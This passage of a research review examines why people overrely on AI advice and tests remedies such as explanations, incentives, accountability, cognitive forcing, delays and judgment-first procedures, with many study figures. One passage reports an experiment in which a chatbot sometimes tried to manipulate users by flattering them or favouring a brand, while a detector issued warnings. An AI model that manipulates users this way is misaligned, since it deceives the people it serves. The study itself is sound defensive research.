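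The pattern mostly matches the invented example. Highlighted paths greatly reduced overreliance on hard mazes but made no measurable difference on easy ones. The researchers had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes but did not find a clear one. Written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, but overreliance was about the same with them as with no explanation. That counts against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation makes people trust the answer, at least for mazes.

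The third study was exploratory and was designed to make the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible. For 15 people, the highlighted path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. A program that can mark where it broke the rules could normally have avoided breaking them, so the blue path is closer to an answer key than to a realistic explanation. The result does suggest that people won't follow advice they can plainly see is wrong.

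In the fifth study, 76 people were offered 100 credits to solve a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits to solve one with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower offer over five rounds to find how many credits each person would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one (95% interval 5 to 29), and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions (10 to 28). The explanations people valued most were also the kind that reduced overreliance.

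The mazes were a favourable test because every wrong suggestion came with an explanation that contained a visible error, whereas the explanations given to the medical students in Wuhan could be fluent but wrong. The researchers also tried to keep trust constant by leaving the AI unnamed and not telling participants how accurate it was. Their results therefore show that effort and reward matter, but don't rule out an effect of trust.

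### Why most explanations save little effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues use their account to explain why explanations did not reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. In those experiments, checking the explanation was about as much work as doing the task. Reading an argument for an answer to a comprehension question takes roughly as long as reading the passage. Estimating the calories in each ingredient of a meal is no easier than estimating the total. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive, which is easy without help, and to answer questions from a law school admission test, where the explanations were hard to follow.

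This explanation is plausible but easy to give afterwards. Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues had begun two studies in which participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and some of them saw the answer highlighted. The researchers expected the highlights to matter more with five paragraphs than with one, and they stopped both studies early when no large effect appeared. They concluded that five paragraphs had not been hard enough, since many participants wrote that they had just skimmed for key words. They gave a similar reason for the disappointing result on medium mazes. If researchers can call a task too easy whenever a prediction fails, their account is hard to refute unless they measure the effort separately and in advance.

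*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The paper compares a highlighted path through a maze to a certificate in computational complexity theory. A person can check a proposed path in the time it takes to follow it, while finding one may take an exhaustive search.

Whether an explanation can be verified doesn't depend on its format, as two of their examples show. Asked where Einstein was born, an AI answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia that says so, which is all the reader needs to check the answer. Asked whether a film review is positive, an AI answers that it is and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects and the theme. That praise is in the review, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. To discover that, the reader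 has to read the whole review, which was the original task.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, then checked whether people working with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five results where the explanation allowed verification. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such improvement. The remaining three did, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. The difference is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the outcomes were published, and a blind classification would be more convincing.

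An explanation can often help a person confirm that an answer is right, but not establish that it is wrong. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the person knows that this route fails, but not that no route exists. They still have to solve the maze, and may wrongly reject an answer that is right despite the faulty route. How much an explanation helps also depends on how the question is worded. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, drawing the route to one exit does little to verify its answer. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest routes to all three would help. For some tasks, no explanation can make the answer verifiable. Whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on future events, so neither the person nor the AI can determine it from the case file.

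They also object to calling every acceptance of a wrong answer overreliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, it is sensible to accept the AI's answer, even in the rare case that it is wrong. They would rather judge people by whether they followed the party more likely to be right. This standard is fair for someone who only wants good answers, but it is less useful for a reviewer.

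### Paying people to be right

If people skip checks because the reward is too small for the effort, paying them more should help. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, using a setting where accepting advice was nearly always a mistake. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers picked details that the language model Step 3.5 Flash got wrong almost every time.

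In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used its recorded wrong answers instead. The gap was wider this time, with people declining 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments added financial incentives for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Experiments 3 and 4 included a reminder of these terms with every question. In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

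| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (on request) | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 (on request) | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (on request, reminders) | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 (on request, reminders) | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (automatic, reminders) | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
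| 4 (automatic, reminders) | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI advice available, people answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Whether they had asked for the advice made little difference. Only experiment 2 measured confidence, which rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale without payment and from 37.7 to 73.5 with it.

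Payment helped somewhat. In experiment 3, paid participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for unpaid participants, and gave more right answers. But they were still much less accurate than people without AI, and far less willing to decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but they found no sign of that in any of the three experiments. The effects of payment and AI advice were additive, and the effect of AI advice was much larger.

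Under the pay rule, answering was worth the risk only if the answer was more likely right than wrong, and anyone could have avoided a loss by declining every question. In experiment 4, the paid group with AI got 14% right, declined 7% and got the remaining 79% wrong. That comes to an average loss of about 39 cents over six questions, compared with about 4 cents for the paid group without AI.

These results all concern film trivia and small sums, with an AI that was almost never right. Marcoccia and colleagues say it remains open whether people would stop declining to the same degree if the AI were usually right. They also did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere.

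Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a larger improvement with a chatbot they had set up to be right on some reasoning puzzles and wrong on others. Each puzzle had an obvious but wrong answer. In one experiment with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. When these people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without pay or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

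But pay and feedback improved unaided performance as well. On a single puzzle without the chatbot, accuracy was 64.2% with pay and feedback and 42.4% without. On puzzles where the chatbot was wrong, the figures were 45.5% and 30.7%. People tried harder and did better, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the group with pay and feedback, compared with about 12 points in the other group. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and few people who review real work find out within seconds whether they were right.

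In another test, described in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters received extra money for accuracy, with and without AI assistance. The bonus did not reduce overreliance or significantly raise overall accuracy, although it seemed to help unassisted raters on the harder items. A bonus can make people try harder, but this improves the result only if they have some way of finding the error, as the maze solvers did.

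Rewarding people for independent work is riskier, because they may do it without real effort. Holstein and colleagues gave each of 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants saw the AI's label and a rough indication of its confidence, then either accepted the label or classified the image themselves. One group earned six pence per correct answer, however they reached it. A second earned three pence per correct answer, plus three more if they had classified the image themselves. A third also earned three pence per correct answer, plus six more if they had classified the image themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

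The first group accepted the label without trying the task on 50.5% of images, the second on 13.0% and the third on 19.9%. But people in the second group often chose to classify an image themselves and then entered the AI's label to collect the bonus. Their accuracy was slightly below the first group's (63.2% against 64.3%). The third group's targeted bonus raised accuracy slightly, to 65.3%, and by much more on the images that people tend to judge better than the AI does (57.3% against 49.9%). That group also found the work more taxing and got through fewer images. A targeted bonus depends on knowing in advance where the AI is likely to be wrong, so it doesn't work when the AI makes an error with high confidence.

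### Holding people accountable

Accountability gives people a reason to be right without paying them, because they expect to have to justify what they did. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced overreliance on automated aids, including the commission errors seen in the cockpit studies. In a smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but accountability removed the difference.

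In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly airline-style cockpit simulations. Imposing accountability on them had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because professionals already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers made that comparison after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

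### What effort leaves to trust and habit

Effort explains the maze results well, but it can't explain why people with AI stopped saying "I don't know". Declining to answer a film question took less effort than requesting the AI's answer and typing it in. Under the pay rule, declining was also the better choice for anyone who doubted the AI's answer. Participants who answered anyway presumably believed the AI, and their confidence ratings support this.

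Effort and reward also don't fully account for the harm explanations can do. A laborious explanation discourages checking, but that should only leave people where they would have been with the advice alone. It doesn't explain why Khanna's medical students accepted more wrong advice when they saw GPT-4o's reasoning. For that to happen, the explanation has to make the answer seem more likely to be right.

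Shaw and Nave provide more direct evidence about trust. In another of their experiments, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. If people accept advice to save effort, time pressure should have made them accept more of it. But those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about equally often with the limit (72.3%) and without it (74.6%). General trust in AI predicted whether people followed the chatbot, while need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, did not clearly predict it.

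The cockpit experiments are harder to explain by effort or reward. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate, and Skitka reports that they underestimated the aid, believing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. They still followed most of the wrong ones. Checking a gauge while tracking a moving target takes some effort, but this looks more like habit, or like leaving the monitoring to the aid. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

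Trust and effort also belong to the same calculation. In the formulas above, checking beats accepting when

(1 − p) × (a × V − E) > C

People have to rely on their own estimate of how often the AI is right, so anything that makes it seem more reliable makes checking seem less worthwhile. On the hard task with a 50-cent reward, a check is worth 8.5 cents to someone who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time. That is enough to justify checking even the laborious explanation, which takes 5 cents of effort. At 95%, a check is worth about 2.1 cents, and only the clear explanation is worth checking. At 99%, it is worth 0.4 cents, less than the half cent of effort that the clear explanation takes, so the person stops checking, whether or not the AI is really that accurate.

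## Cognitive forcing functions and delayed answers

Someone who thinks an AI is right 99% of the time has little reason to check its next answer, and a clearer explanation won't help if they never read it. Some designers therefore add a cognitive forcing function, a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick acceptance and makes the person think before going on. For example, a program may wait half a minute before showing its answer, or show it only when the person asks.

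### Medical origins and dual-process theory

Cognitive forcing comes from research on diagnostic error. Doctors who misdiagnose a patient often have the knowledge they need, but they settle too early on a familiar pattern or put the evidence together badly. In 2003 Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, published an article on "cognitive forcing strategies" for clinical decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

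Hospitals have used several cognitive forcing functions. With a checklist, the doctor goes through causes that are easy to forget. In a diagnostic time-out, the doctor pauses to review the case before committing to a diagnosis. Doctors may also have to rule out an alternative. For example, a doctor who suspects heartburn must first explain why it isn't a heart attack.

An alternative to forcing functions is to teach doctors about biases in advance and hope they notice when one is affecting them. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes cognitive bias as an important source of diagnostic error and a difficult subject to teach. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which interventions at the time of the decision improved diagnosis more than education did. In Skitka's cockpit experiments, the word "Verify" beside each instruction also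 appeared at the time of the decision, but it had no effect. Students could ignore it more easily than they could ignore a forcing function.

Dual-process theory suggests why this might work. It divides thinking into System 1, which is fast, automatic and based on rules of thumb, and System 2, which is slow, deliberate and tiring. People make most decisions with System 1, usually with good results, and much of an expert's skill is quick pattern recognition. But System 1 also leads to predictable errors, and people often don't switch to System 2 when they need it.

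Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people form a general rule about an AI, such as "this program is usually right", and apply it to every case, rarely reasoning through each piece of advice. Someone following such a rule doesn't examine an explanation closely enough to notice an error in the advice.

This explanation overlaps with the theory that people weigh the effort of checking against its reward, since System 2 thinking takes effort. In practice, though, easier checks or higher stakes should be enough for people who weigh effort against reward, while people who act on habit may need something to interrupt them. Buçinca and colleagues did not observe which kind of thinking their participants used, so their experiment tests the designs more than the theory.

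### The meal experiment

Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. They first chose which ingredient to remove, then chose its replacement, each from a separate list of about ten. Someone guessing at random would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

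The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. For 75% of the meals, it correctly identified the ingredient to remove. For the others, it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested removing the one with the second most carbohydrates, which was always a low-carbohydrate food. The experiment compared six designs.

| Design | What participants saw |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | The photograph and the two lists |
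| Explanation | The ingredients the AI had recognised and its four best replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure |
| On request (forcing) | The same as "Explanation", but only after clicking a button |
| Update (forcing) | No advice until they had given an answer, then the explanation and a chance to change the answer |
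| Wait (forcing) | A message that the AI was processing the image, then the explanation after 30 seconds |

Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different design in each block. The first question in each block was practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other twelve. The analysis covered 199 of the 260 people recruited online. Most of those left out had repeatedly chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate.

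The main results compare the two explanation designs with the three forcing designs.

| | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient removed, AI wrong | n/a | 27% | 26% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
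| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations did 41 percentage points worse than people with no AI. Cognitive forcing narrowed that gap by 19 points, but people still did much better without AI advice.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the forcing and explanation designs. If the AI is right on 75% of questions, the averages in the table imply that when it was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing. Per 100 questions, forcing would then catch about five more of the AI's errors and lose about four more right answers. Accuracy would hardly change, but a reviewer would still benefit from forcing if approving a wrong answer is at least as harmful as rejecting a right one.

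The AI's mistakes were also fairly easy to check, because the screen listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and people could compare the list with the photograph to see what was missing. When the AI was wrong, people who saw explanations removed the right ingredient only 8% of the time, while about half of those without AI did so on the same questions. This supports the view that people were following a general rule about the AI, since a lack of knowledge or a laborious check can't account for such a large drop. The small payment may also have contributed. Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, and only the best performer in each batch received a bonus.

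### What the experiment shows about each forcing design

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, but this is weak evidence that they work equally well. The comparison between forcing and explanations covers 663 decisions on wrong advice, or about 130 by some 44 people for each of the five designs. A moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample of that size. The experiment supports forcing designs as a group but doesn't show that each one works.

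The researchers expected the on-request design to be a light form of forcing, because people might pay more attention to an explanation they had asked for. It also avoids giving people unsolicited advice, which they sometimes resist. But someone who never clicks the button is working without AI, and such people caught about half the errors in this experiment. The catch rate can therefore rise even if nobody examines the advice more carefully. If nearly everyone clicks, the design may do very little. In the film trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who had to request the AI's answer got only slightly more questions right than people who received it automatically.

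In the update design, the researchers expected people to become curious when the AI's answer differed from their own, and to read the explanation to find out why. That can't happen when the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer. The design has people make their own judgment first, an approach that other experiments have tested more thoroughly.

The wait design gives people time to form their own answer and then compare the AI's explanation with it. Unlike the update design, it doesn't require them to answer, and someone can spend the 30 seconds looking at another screen.

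### Why waiting can help

A delay can change whether accepting advice is worth more than working alone. In the earlier invented example of a hard task with a 10-cent reward, accepting the advice was worth 8 cents. Working alone was worth 4.5 cents after subtracting 5 cents for effort.

Suppose that 4 of the 5 cents of effort are the value of the person's time, and the other cent is the strain of thinking. If the program now withholds its answer for as long as the task takes, accepting is worth only

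8 − 4 = 4 cents

because the person has to sit through the wait. Working alone is still worth 4.5 cents, since the person can solve the task during the wait. Thinking has become the better choice because it no longer takes any extra time.

The delay only works if the person has nothing better to do while waiting. Someone who can answer email in the meantime gets the 4 cents of time back, so accepting the AI's answer is worth 8 cents again and the delay has no effect. Even when the delay works, it leaves the person with 4.5 cents instead of 8, so they have a reason to dislike it. The benefit goes to whoever depends on the answer, which is now right 95% of the time instead of 80%.

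Barber, Karahalios and colleagues (2019) tested delay on its own in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. In experiments online and in person, participants made simple visual judgments with the help of an algorithm that responded quickly or slowly. When responses were slow, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less.

*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020), a thesis on these studies by one of the researchers, reports interviews with the in-person participants. They often spent the wait thinking about the task and comparing how they and the algorithm had reached their estimates. They could do this because a few seconds are enough to form an opinion about a picture. The same pause would be too short to review a long contract independently.

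Waiting can also affect how much people trust the answer. *Slow Response Times Undermine Trust in Algorithmic (but Not Human) Predictions* (2020) reports that people see prediction as hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so a slow response can make an algorithm look less reliable. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* warns that with newer AI systems, people may instead take a longer wait as a sign of a better answer and trust it too much.

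If a delay merely makes people suspicious, they will reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. Suspicion may explain part of the result of the meal experiment, where people apparently followed correct advice slightly less under forcing. But it doesn't explain the results of Barber and colleagues, whose participants followed good algorithms more when the response was slow.

### More time after the AI has answered

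A program can also show its answer immediately and then give people more time to reconsider it. Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow* as a remedy for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. Adjusting away from that answer takes effort, so people often stop too soon.

They describe anchoring with a modified form of Bayes' rule. Suppose a person has to predict whether a student will pass or fail a course. The odds that they give to "fail" are

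(evidence ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The evidence ratio measures how strongly the student's record supports "fail" over "pass", and the AI ratio measures the same for the AI's prediction. The prior odds are what the person believed at the start. For an unbiased person, all three exponents are 1. A person anchored to the AI's prediction has a β above 1.

Suppose the record favours "fail" by 3 to 1 and the person had no view beforehand. The AI predicts "pass" and is right two thirds of the time, so its ratio is 1/2. With β = 1, the odds of "fail" are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, and the person correctly overrules the AI. With β = 2, they are 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, and the person follows the AI.

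In their first experiment, 47 people made 36 such predictions about real students after practising on 15 others. The AI's prediction was on the screen from the start, and participants had to stay on each case for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds. In eight cases of medium difficulty, the researchers had replaced the AI's correct prediction with the wrong one. Participants disagreed with these planted errors 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. The estimated increase was about one percentage point per extra second (95% interval 0.1 to 1.8).

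In the other 28 cases, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The AI's overall accuracy of 58.3% implies that it was wrong in seven of those cases too. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that extra time didn't help because participants knew no more than the AI in these cases. Time seems to help people use knowledge they already have.

In the second experiment, 479 people each made 40 predictions. The researchers trained a new AI without three of the facts that participants could see, such as weekly study time, so that participants could sometimes know better than the AI. One group worked without the AI. The others saw its predictions and had the same average time per case, but the time was divided among the cases in different ways. Two groups had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, and one of them also saw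 whether the confidence was "low" or "high".

| Group | Accuracy when the AI was wrong with low confidence | Accuracy over all cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, 25 seconds per case | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AI, about 18 seconds per case | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| AI, extra time when confidence was low | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| AI, extra time and the reason for it | 43.8% | 61.9% |

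Extra time for the doubtful cases raised accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong by only about one point. Also telling people the reason for the extra time raised it by another six, a significant improvement over the other groups with AI. No group saw the AI's confidence without getting extra time, so the confidence label alone may have produced this improvement. People who had 25 seconds but no AI were still far more accurate on these cases, so extra time did not make up for having seen a wrong answer.

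People given extra time without being told why also agreed with the AI less often when it was confident, 84% of the time compared with about 88% in the groups with constant or random timing. The researchers suggest that spending longer on the low-confidence cases made the AI seem worse than it was.

Some of what looks like anchoring in these experiments may be misplaced trust. To make people rely on the AI, the researchers told them that it was 85% accurate. In the example above, someone who believed this would use an AI ratio of 0.15/0.85, so the odds of "fail" would be 3 × 0.15/0.85, or about 0.53. They would then follow the AI even if they weighed the evidence without bias. Extra time doesn't correct a false belief about the AI's accuracy.

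### Time pressure

Many people who use AI advice are short of time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had participants play doctors prescribing medicine to sick aliens. They had to work out the right medicine from each alien's symptoms and its individual set of treatment rules. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation before deciding, and some saw them only after giving a first answer. Others got a random mix of cases with advice up front, cases with delayed advice and cases without AI, and some had no AI at all.

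In an experiment with 316 people, everyone had a single 20-minute session, and some also had timers meant to make them finish each puzzle quickly. Among people with timers, those who saw the advice first overrelied more and answered faster than those with other kinds of help. The researchers did not find that pattern among people without timers.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the timers appeared in alternate five-minute blocks. People changed how they used the advice when they first came under time pressure, then largely kept the new behaviour after the timers had gone. People may therefore continue to work hurriedly on cases for which they have plenty of time.

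Time pressure doesn't always increase overreliance. In Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments, a 30-second limit made no real difference to how often people followed wrong answers. That result covers only people who chose to consult the chatbot, many of whom may have meant to follow it anyway. Swaroop and colleagues also cite work by Cao and others in which time pressure raised or lowered reliance depending on the task and the stage at which the pressure began.

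### Later tests of forcing

More recent experiments have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. In one, Danry and colleagues (2023) found that presenting the AI's assessment as a question instead of a statement helped people judge whether an argument was logical, more than an explanation or no feedback did. Designers now also use short questions to make people examine an AI agent's plan before they see its draft.

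In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) showed people only part of the AI's solution, so that they had to work out the rest. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more.

This fits the maze experiments, where a highlighted path let people see that a suggestion was wrong. When a complete solution reveals the error, hiding part of it may remove the evidence people need. Partial explanations may work better where complete ones are fluent and persuasive, as with the medical students in Wuhan, but that would need a separate test.

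According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, Vejandla and others (2026) found that three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric violence risk, particularly among participants low in need for cognition. Changing the advice itself worked better in a related experiment, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions showed no bias without AI, but they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men when a biased AI recommended what to do. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the same kind of AI only flagged features of the case.

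Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested cognitive forcing in longer conversations. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. In one group, a separate program displayed a warning whenever it detected manipulation. In another, participants also had to write a reply to the warning. Two other groups learned about manipulation beforehand, one of them with a writing exercise, and a control group received no help.

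Participants in the control group followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Simple warnings reduced this to 53.7%. Participants whose warnings required a reply followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the control group. Neither form of advance briefing significantly reduced the rate.

The two warning groups did not differ significantly from each other either, so the results don't show that the written reply made the warnings worse. With only 30 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The researchers suggest that writing a reply may have distracted people from the conversation, or led them to think up justifications for what they already wanted to do. Both explanations are guesses, because the study did not measure attention or reasoning.

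### Dislike, and who benefits

People may refuse to use a program that keeps interrupting them. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes the psychologist Giuseppe Riva as saying that consumers "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands". He expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate more friction. The article also says that participants in the meal experiment disliked the forcing designs.

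People in that experiment rated the forcing designs only slightly less favorably than the explanation designs. On a five-point scale, their average willingness to make frequent use of the system was 3.62 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for the explanation designs, and their average trust was 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was statistically significant. People did find the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but they found the task about equally difficult with both. People who trusted and liked their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which is clearer evidence of a conflict between preference and performance.

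The benefits of forcing may also depend on need for cognition. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* summarises evidence from several fields that people high in this trait seek more information and process it more deeply. Buçinca and colleagues measured the trait with four questions and split participants at the median score. The figures below cover only the questions on which the AI was wrong.

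| | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High need for cognition: right ingredient removed | 8% | 29% |
| Low need for cognition: right ingredient removed | 9% | 26% |
| High need for cognition: both choices right | 2% | 11% |
| Low need for cognition: both choices right | 3% | 6% |
| High need for cognition: AI's wrong ingredient removed | 77% | 57% |
| Low need for cognition: AI's wrong ingredient removed | 50% | 37% |

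Cognitive forcing helped people both high and low in need for cognition find the right ingredient to remove, by 21 points in one group and 17 in the other. The researchers' conclusion that it mainly benefits people high in need for cognition is based more on how often participants got both choices right. Only the high group improved significantly on that measure, by nine points compared with three for the low group. With standard errors of about two points on each figure, the difference between those gains could be due to chance.

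People high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy hard thinking, also accepted the AI's wrong ingredient more often than the others did with either kind of design, although they did better on the task overall. The others made more mistakes of their own. Willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 with explanations to 3.44 with forcing among people high in need for cognition, but did not fall in the other group. Swaroop and colleagues found only marginal correlations between personality traits and overreliance.

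In their experiments, how much a person overrelied on the AI in the first half of a session was a better predictor of how much they did so in the second. A program could track this and interrupt only the people who need it. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using the most effective forcing functions only in cases where they are likely to improve the decision. That requires predicting which cases those are, and the prediction could miss an error that the AI makes with high confidence.

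Selective forcing could also make people accept advice more readily when it comes without an interruption. Without time pressure, Swaroop's participants overrelied more on immediate advice when they received it on only some puzzles than when they received it on all of them. The researchers call this a scarcity effect, and it might not carry over to forcing.

There is little evidence on whether forcing keeps working over weeks or months. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have mainly tested it within single sessions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security studies in which people stopped noticing repeated warnings, although varying the warnings' appearance slowed the decline. *Who Does What?* mentions research in which forcing made automation bias worse, and also mentions the risk of "alert fatigue"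 among physicians. A doctor who meets the same 30-second pause hundreds of times may learn to wait it out without thinking about the patient.

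## Asking for an independent judgment first

In a judgment-first procedure, people record their own answer before they see the AI's, as in the "update" design in the meal experiment. A doctor has to come up with a diagnosis in order to enter one, whereas a delay only requires waiting.

The procedure could reduce overreliance in two ways. People examine the evidence before the AI's answer can influence how they read it, and they then have their own answer to compare with the AI's. Someone who sees "pneumonia" beside an X-ray may easily feel they would have said the same. If they have already written "heart failure", they can see that they disagree with the AI and that at least one of the two diagnoses needs rechecking.

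### Anchoring and the weight of advice

Advice that people see first can become an anchor. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number biases the estimates people make after seeing it. When people see the number also matters. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a number either before or after reading background information, then made an estimate. On average, their estimates covered about 51% of the distance from the number to the true value when the number came first, and 68% when it came after the information.

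*First Impressions* (2026) found a similar effect with AI-written summaries of user reviews. The summaries moved people's ratings more when shown before the reviews than after, while the reviews had the same influence in either order.

When people give numerical estimates before and after seeing advice, researchers can measure how far it moved them by calculating

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

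Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The AI estimates 40%, and the pathologist revises their estimate to 28%. The weight of advice is (28 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is negative if they moved away from the advice, and undefined if the advice matched their initial estimate.

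Giving even a modest weight to the AI's estimate can change a decision. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If the true share is 20%, the pathologist would correctly reject the sample based on the first estimate but wrongly accept it based on the final one, even though the final estimate is closer to the pathologist's first estimate than to the AI's. Any weight above 0.25 would have had the same result.

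A high weight is not in itself a sign of bias. If the person's and the AI's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is

(person's typical error)² ÷ [(person's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

This gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.5 if the person and the AI are equally accurate, and 0.8 if the person's typical error is twice the AI's. People often give advice less weight than that. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite average weights of about 0.3 for advice in general, 0.45 for advice from algorithms and 0.54 for general practitioners using AI to estimate cancer risk.

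The measure doesn't work for yes-or-no questions, so researchers instead count how often people switch answers, as Schemmer and colleagues did, or compare confidence before and after the advice, as in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026).

### Early experiments on the order of judgment

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested asking people for their own prediction before showing them an algorithm's. Online, 1,156 people estimated how likely criminal defendants were to be arrested again or miss their court date if released before trial, and 732 people estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Everyone read 40 short profiles of real cases. Some worked alone, some saw the algorithm's prediction with the profile, and some made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the algorithm's. Other groups saw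 the algorithm presented in different ways, such as with an explanation.

The score for each prediction was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Predicting a 30% chance of default for someone who repaid therefore scored 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

| | Pretrial release | Loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's prediction shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
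| Judgment first: initial prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Judgment first: final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
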